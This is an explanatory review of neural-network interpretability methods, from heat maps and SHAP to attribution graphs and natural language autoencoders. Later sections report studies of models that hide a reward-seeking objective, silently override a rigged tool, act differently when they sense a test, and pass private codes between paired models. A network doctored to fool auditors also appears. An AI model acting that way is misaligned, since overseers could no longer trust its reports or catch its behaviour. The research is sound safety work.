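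In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the remaining weights had a description that reliably passed, and in a second sparse model 9.6% did. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that reliably passes. Even from a description that passes, people learn only when a weight matters, not what it does.

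A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both the computation and the size as unsolved problems. Gao and colleagues do not expect to train the most capable models this way.

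They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a first experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, predicting a colon at the end of a line.

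## What do heat maps and diagrams of a neural network show?

Most neural networks have neither named concepts nor sparse connections. To show what one of these networks does, researchers colour the parts of an input that affect its output, create images that strongly activate one of its units, or draw diagrams of the internal features that led to an answer.

### Heat maps from gradients

A network that sorts photographs computes a score *S* for each class, such as "western grebe". The simplest heat map shows how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

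*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

The gradient has one number for each number in the input *x*, measuring how much the output would change if that input number changed slightly. A computer can calculate all of these in a single backward pass through the network, then colour each pixel according to the size of its number. For a model that is a weighted sum, *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*, the gradient is the weights *w₁* and *w₂*, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In a neural network, the gradient differs from input to input and describes only the effect of very small changes.

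That can hide an important variable. Suppose a lender's score rises by one point for every €1,000 of monthly income up to €2,000 and then stays level. For an applicant who earns €3,000, the gradient for income is zero, although her income earned her two points. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input *x̄* to the real one:

IG(*x*) = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* d*α*

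With an income of zero as the baseline, the gradient is 1 for the first two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 gives the two points. Photographs have no obvious baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even when the network recognises a bird by its black head.

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. In the networks it was designed for, the last layer that still preserves the layout of the picture holds a stack of small grids, each recording where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to weight each grid, then adds up the weighted grids and stretches the sum over the photograph, producing a soft blob over part of the picture. Guided backpropagation gives much sharper images. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies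 that sharper image by the Grad-CAM map.

### SHAP and its bars

For tables of data, the usual display is a row of bars from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input variables and the payout is the model's output. The share of variable *j* is

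*φⱼ* = Σ [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × (*v*(*T* with *j*) − *v*(*T*))

The sum runs over every set *T* of variables that doesn't include *j*, *n* is the number of variables, and *v*(*T*) is the expected output when only the variables in *T* are known. In other words, SHAP adds the variables one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes when *j* is added, and averages that change over all possible orders.

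SHAP handles the earlier case of a lender who accepts anyone with savings or a guarantor. When an applicant had both, erasing one at a time made neither seem to matter. In SHAP, whichever is added first changes the output from 0 (refusal) to 1 (loan), and the second changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½.

For a weighted sum, the formula shrinks to *φⱼ* = *wⱼ* × (*xⱼ* − average of *xⱼ*). Take the lender's original points table, and suppose that 70% of applicants have no missed payments, 50% have the higher income and 40% have an old account. The applicant who missed a payment but meets the other two conditions gets these bars:

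- missed payment: 30 × (0 − 0.7) = −21
- income: 20 × (1 − 0.5) = +10
- account: 10 × (1 − 0.4) = +6

The bars add up to −5, the difference between her 30 points and the average of 35. But if the lender compares her with a group in which only 20% have no missed payments, the first bar shrinks to −6 and the total becomes +10. The second chart makes her application look rather good, although the lender refused it and neither she nor the model has changed. Both charts are correct, but a reader needs to know the comparison group to understand either.

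With 30 variables there are more than a billion sets, so for most models SHAP programs only estimate the shares. They also have to fill in the "unknown" variables, often with values taken from other people. This can create impossible applicants like those in TREPAN's invented cases.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues worried that researchers were choosing heat map methods by how good the pictures looked, so they devised two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the heat map at each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

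In the first test, Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers, but Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers they scrambled. These last two kinds of map also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a neural network.

In an integrated gradients heat map of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network's layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which is the photograph itself. Someone who judged this map by eye might think that the scrambled network still recognised the bird.

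*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly revised these results, finding that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the task. If each photograph contains one object, a map that traces the object looks reasonable for almost any network. The researchers therefore put several objects in one image and trained different networks to respond to different ones, such as the digit or the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these modified tests, so the tests give no reason to prefer either method, according to the paper.

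Guided backpropagation can therefore tell apart networks that look at different objects, at least in images built for the purpose. That doesn't make it reliable for ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed when the network's learned weights were scrambled. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, still reports the 2018 conclusion that maps of this kind cannot effectively help users understand a model. Researchers still use the scrambling test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image network designed to show the contribution of each patch of a picture, and the maps changed greatly, as they should. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and such a map could still mark the wrong pixels.

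### Heat maps and radiologists

Researchers can look for wrong pixels by comparing heat maps with marks drawn by experts. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the best-known comparison, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. They tested seven widely used methods on chest X-rays and found that the heat maps located signs of disease less well than human clinicians did. The Harvard account concludes that heat maps may not yet be ready for practical use.

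*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) tests a different design using the X-rays and radiologists' outlines from that study. Its network cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately, and averages the scores. If four squares scored 6, 1, −1 and −2, the average would be 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. A map of these scores shows exactly how much each square contributed to the decision, much as a points table does.

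The design was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type. Its chance of ranking a random patient with a given finding above one without it was 0.907, against 0.908 for the ordinary network. Its average hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's strongest point falls inside the radiologists' outline, was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network.

The two networks may have relied on different parts of the X-rays, so this doesn't prove that Grad-CAM described the ordinary network badly. Even the map of squares missed the outline in more than half of the cases. Coarse squares may explain some of those misses, but in others the network may have responded to something else. Wienholt and colleagues mention an earlier network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the small "L" or "R" that marks the side of the patient's body. A faithful map of that network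 should highlight the letter and would do badly in a comparison with radiologists. They also point out that a map that outlines fluid around the lungs is a poor explanation if the network based its decision on something elsewhere in the picture.

Results vary widely between tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM heat maps with radiologists' outlines of lung lesions on 912 images. On average, the overlap was 72% of the total area the two covered, and the heat map's strongest point was inside the outline 91% of the time. Such agreement makes it less likely that the network used a stray letter, but doesn't rule out that it also used something else.

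Some studies ask doctors only whether the maps look right. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of chest X-rays and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. The chest fills most of a chest X-ray, so even a map drawn at random would often pass. All 100 maps also came from X-rays the network had classified correctly, although doctors most need a warning when it is wrong. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* is more careful, noting that a heat map in an anatomically sensible place does not show that the model relies on medically meaningful features.

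### Images that excite one unit

A heat map concerns one input, whereas a feature visualisation is meant to show what one unit of the network responds to in general. To make one, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. A unit that responds to feathers might produce an image full of feather-like textures. Researchers have used these images to describe early layers as detecting textures and later ones parts of objects.

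Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether a network processes visualisations of its units the way it processes photographs. They visualised the units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, where each unit stands for a known class. They compared the activations that these images and photographs produced in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

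If the synthetic cat showed what makes the network recognise cats, it should score close to 1. It scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, which means its activations resembled those from a real cat photo about as much as a pizza photo's would. The score rose in the last third, but this is only weak evidence that the image shows what the network recognises, because the program made it to excite the "cat" unit at the end.

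Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports this for last-layer units in one network, using one method of making the images. A difference in how the earliest layers process synthetic and natural images would not matter much, since a synthetic cat may have unusual colours and edges. The difference in the middle layers is more serious, because those layers are supposed to detect the parts and textures shown in well-known visualisations.

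Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to the network can fake the images. They added a few units that detect whether an input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switch the network's behaviour to match. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation could show anything, even the Mona Lisa. When they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could deceive an outside auditor this way, although they think this may rarely be plausible. They also proved that, in general, the input that most excites a unit reveals little about its response to other inputs. They recommend using the images, together with real examples and other evidence, to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

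### Features in a language model

Single units are an awkward starting point in language models, because each one can take part in many concepts. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation *h* from a small selection of directions *dᵢ*:

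*ĥ* = *a₁d₁* + *a₂d₂* + …, with most of the amounts *aᵢ* at zero

Training penalises both the error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and the use of too many directions at once. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has activations of 768 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder for it may have 32,768 directions. Each direction is a candidate feature and is often active on something recognisable, such as a place name or a type of grammatical construction.

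As Šekrst and Geld point out, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't require the directions to mean anything to people. A person or another language model names each feature later by looking at texts on which it is active and writing down what those texts have in common. The name may be wrong even if it fits every example. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe such a mistake in their work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They thought that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They were able to discover this because they could check the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. A feature that seems to concern refusals can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible input.

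A model can have hundreds of features active at once, so researchers also want to know which ones matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can identify them. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on GPT-2's features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's answer. Then they strengthened 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each change shifted the model's prediction between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

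Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 when the probe was a weighted sum and 0.28 when it was a small neural network. Even at 0.28, one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other, though Xie and Al-Moubayed call the 0.26 correlation moderate. SHAP scores didn't help predict whether a feature would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". Those correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither reliably different from zero. The weights of the weighted-sum probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

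For the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another far better, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They still predicted the effects poorly, even though researchers sometimes take agreement between methods as a sign that they are right.

SHAP explained the probe, while the effects came from GPT-2, which may use the features differently. A surrogate has the same weakness. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. It also provides little evidence about SHAP charts for loan applications, where SHAP can score the input variables of the model that makes the decision. The result comes from one layer of one small, old model on a single task.

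### Drawing the route to an answer

Unlike a list of scores, an attribution graph shows how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues draw it as a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next.

Researchers can't draw the diagram directly from the language model, so they first build a replacement model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers that process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues replace the second kind with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts those layers' output using only a few active features at a time. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they used up to 30 million features. In tests on a much smaller 18-layer model, which excluded the easiest cases, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50%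 of the time.

That is a poor agreement rate for a surrogate. So when the researchers study a particular prompt, they add the difference between the original's output and the replacement's at each layer, as "error nodes", and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is no evidence of faithfulness, because the corrections guarantee it.

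The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A* = *aₛ* × *w*

where *aₛ* is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.5. Adding up all the arrows that lead into a feature gives its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential nodes, which cuts their number to about a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

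*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes such diagrams for Claude Haiku 3.5. In the diagram for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". Together these activate "say Austin". A direct arrow also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

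To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model:

- With "Dallas" suppressed, "Texas" became weaker while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.
- With "capital" suppressed, "say a capital" became weaker while "Texas" hardly changed.
- With "say a capital" suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

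They then made the swap described earlier, using California features from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. These results fit the diagram well.

A graph can also reveal a step that the output doesn't show. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because the replacement model had no features for the words.

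### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the published examples come from that quarter. They believe that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The biggest gap in these graphs is attention. The method copies the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph can show which information moved from one word to another but not why. When Claude Haiku 3.5 has to choose from a list the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answers "B" because something marked option B as correct. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is what readers would most want to know.

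Error nodes are another problem, because nobody can interpret them or trace what led to them. In one case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing what suppressed these features, but the graph won't show them unless a researcher suspects they matter and adds them.

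Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the arrows that do appear match the original model by removing features one at a time. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. That is much higher than the figures for SHAP in GPT-2, though the two experiments are too different to compare directly. The match was good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. In the case studies, the researchers also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the most effect. These tests therefore support the main steps in a diagram better than the individual arrows.

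Interpreting the graphs is slow. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained reader usually understands a graph within one or two hours when the method works, and testing that interpretation can take longer. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that lets other researchers draw graphs for publicly available models, but the researchers still have to interpret the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on the method for safety checks. They write that finding nothing suspicious in the graphs would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the graphs missed a problem.

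## Can a network's internal state be translated into sentences?

Attribution graphs are slow to interpret partly because someone has to work out what their features represent. Language models can do some of that work by describing a network's internal parts in ordinary English. These descriptions are easy to read, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

### Labels for single neurons

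In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to label the neurons of GPT-2, the individual units in its layers. Researchers later used the same procedure to name sparse autoencoder features. Šekrst and Geld explain that a label's score depends on how well it predicts the neuron's activity on other text. If the label is "words about money", the neuron should be active on "salary" and inactive on "river".

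Bills and colleagues pointed out that this score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely accompanies it. If passages about money nearly always contain digits, the labels "money" and "digits" will score about the same. Their scores will differ only on unusual text, such as a list of dates.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use a test that can break such correlations. A language model writes 40 new examples that match a description and 40 that don't, and the description passes if the neuron is significantly more active on the matching ones. Since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, they first split its weights into separate directions and describe each one. In two language models, 46% to 71% of these descriptions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions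 based on sparse autoencoder features and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

Even a correct label only describes what tends to activate one neuron. Someone investigating a strange answer usually wants to know what the whole activation contained at one point in one conversation.

### Asking questions about an activation

LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers use conversations where they already know the answer, such as one where an earlier instruction tells them that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics. They take an activation from that conversation, ask how the assistant engages the user, and train the reading model to answer that the assistant presents logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues call such reading models activation oracles, and found that they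 answer better if they are first trained to recover the surrounding text from an activation.

This training data limits what an oracle can learn. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can train an oracle only on facts they can obtain themselves. They know what topic they assigned to an assistant, for example, but they can't look up whether it privately treated a conversation as a test. To answer that kind of question, an oracle has to generalise from easier ones, and researchers have no known answers to check it against.

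The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian may guess yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. The researchers used a simple training recipe and one narrow data set, so better oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

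### Training on a round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. An NLA has two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text. Training requires no questions or known answers because it only compares the rebuilt activation with the original. Both models start as copies of the target model, the language model the researchers want to understand. The target model stays unchanged.

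1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, with *h* in the place of one token. It writes a description *z* of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads *z* and produces a new activation, AR(*z*).
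4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the loss.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since a computer can calculate how each of its weights affects the distance. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because it chooses words, and the distance doesn't change smoothly from one word to another. For each activation it writes several descriptions, and each receives a reward equal to minus its error. If four descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training makes descriptions like the last one more likely and those like the first less likely.

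Training fails if the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a step called a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of passages that broke off at random points and asked it which features a language model would use to predict what came next. For a passage on Korean history that ended in "Annals of the Jos", its summary included the need to complete the dynasty's name, Joseon. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

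Claude Opus 4.5 saw the passages but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Nothing in the loss requires readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, training subtracts a penalty from the verbalizer's reward, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

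*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) × log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*))

Here *q*(*w*) is the probability the verbalizer gave to the next token *w* after the warm start, and *p*(*w*) is the probability it gives now. If the probabilities haven't changed, *D* is 0. If two tokens were equally likely and one now has a probability of 0.9, *D* is about 0.37. The penalty therefore keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries.

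The fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This score compares activations, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true, or that the description covers 70% of what the model was doing.

Each doubling of the training steps raises the fraction by about the same amount, so further improvement takes more and more training. For an open model with 27 billion weights, raising the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The finished verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million tokens.

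### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what they found in the descriptions with other methods. They returned to the couplet in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", this time using Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and calculated Δ, the difference between the two rebuilt activations. Then they added it to the real activation:

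new *h* = *h* + *α* × ‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. When it was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

This shows that the description picked out something that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edit contained the word "mouse" and might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere.

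Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one activation and applied the difference as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. They concluded that the descriptions had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but say it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The behaviour is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

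### A rigged tool and faulty training data

In a test of honesty, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions of its internal state suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

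The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where the answer came from, but provides little evidence for or against this interpretation.

The most useful case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

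Because the signs appeared so early and persisted, the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples. The NLA had helped them decide where to look, and the finding doesn't depend on every sentence in its descriptions being true.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

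Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently because it recognises them as tests. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent this suspicion internally without writing it. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and described the activations there. A grading model then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus regarded the situation as a test. One description with such signs was enough to count the whole transcript as "aware". The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

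Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude.ai. The rate was above 5% in ten of sixteen tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

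Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- It was generally higher on tests than on real use. Two of 50 internal coding conversations also counted as aware, but both were about designing tests.
- It rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. This happened on all six tests they tried.
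- It fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, on all eleven tests they tried, although several of the differences could be noise.

The percentages are hard to interpret. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, because each transcript has 50 descriptions. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare sets of conversations.

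Šekrst and Geld argue that the controls don't fully justify the label "awareness". A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to all three in the same way. A model can recognise a familiar format without concluding that its actions have no real consequences. The objection is especially relevant to SWE-bench, where some descriptions named the benchmark.

### Finding a hidden motive

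The auditing test used a model with a known hidden objective, the one trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. Researchers first trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of such scoring systems, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. The auditor, another language model, had to discover that the model's odd habits came from its knowledge of these biases.

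Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for inspecting the model. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias. The researchers had not used the invented documents to train the NLA.

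Even so, the auditors failed in at least 85% of runs. When they could search the documents from the model's initial training, they did well with search alone, and adding an NLA did not help. An NLA trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not of the scoring system.

It is also unclear where the successful descriptions came from. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. Its description of the Oxford study may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. In that case, the description might still help an auditor looking for the objective, but it would be a poor guide to what the model was processing at that moment.

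### Plausible themes, invented details

NLA descriptions often contain details that never appeared in the conversation. In the rhyme experiment, one included a line about wearing a white jacket while painting. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other specifics. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

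The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a related false claim than an unrelated one. The results were too noisy to identify false claims reliably in a single description. Repetition was a more practical sign of truth, since true claims appeared more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

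If true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones, longer training should reduce false claims, but their rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as the reconstructions improved.

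They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could choose the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The wrong names share sounds and spellings with the right one, and these fragments may help the reconstructor.

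Training can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues show that when all activations have a length of 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description *z* is

2 − 2 × ‖*μ*(*z*)‖

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero. The error is 2 with the description and 2 without it, so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

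Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" then helps, because the noisy copy may not show whether the activation points right or up. On the same three models, Flow-NLA produced about as much useful information with less growth in unsupported claims, though its reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

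### How much depends on a single claim?

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested the reconstruction score by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative. The reconstruction counts as depending on a claim if the replacement lowers the score by more than a set threshold. The test covered 1,517 specific claims from one of the released NLAs, for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA's descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test detected dependence for only 2.1% of the claims at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02, and 1.6% at 0.10.

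These figures are lower bounds, because the test often misses real dependence. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the reconstruction score revealed that topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims just as often, 2.1% would become about 7.5%, though the two tests differ too much for this to be a proper correction.

Other results suggest that the score depends mainly on the general subject. The descriptions kept 89% of their score when paraphrased but only 4% when Dingeto masked the words that carried the content. He also tried to read specific facts from the activations with a simple linear reader and mostly failed. The verbalizer may therefore be adding details that the activation doesn't contain, at least in a form that a linear reader can use.

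Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result in a different test of one released NLA. He used the reconstructor to pick which of several descriptions best fitted an activation. It picked the NLA's own description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative differed only by one false claim, it picked the original just 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The test also depends on the NLA's own descriptions being true, which is doubtful given how many unsupported claims Lek and colleagues found.

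### When false words carry information

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on invented stories, where he knew every fact. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her at a market with a mirror, yet the description scored 0.94. Changing the false word "market" lowered the score by 0.10, while changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned to use "market" as a signal for something else.

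Such private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbalizer, the coded words lost most of their effect, but true claims still had an effect. This suggests the problem came from conventions shared by one pair of models.

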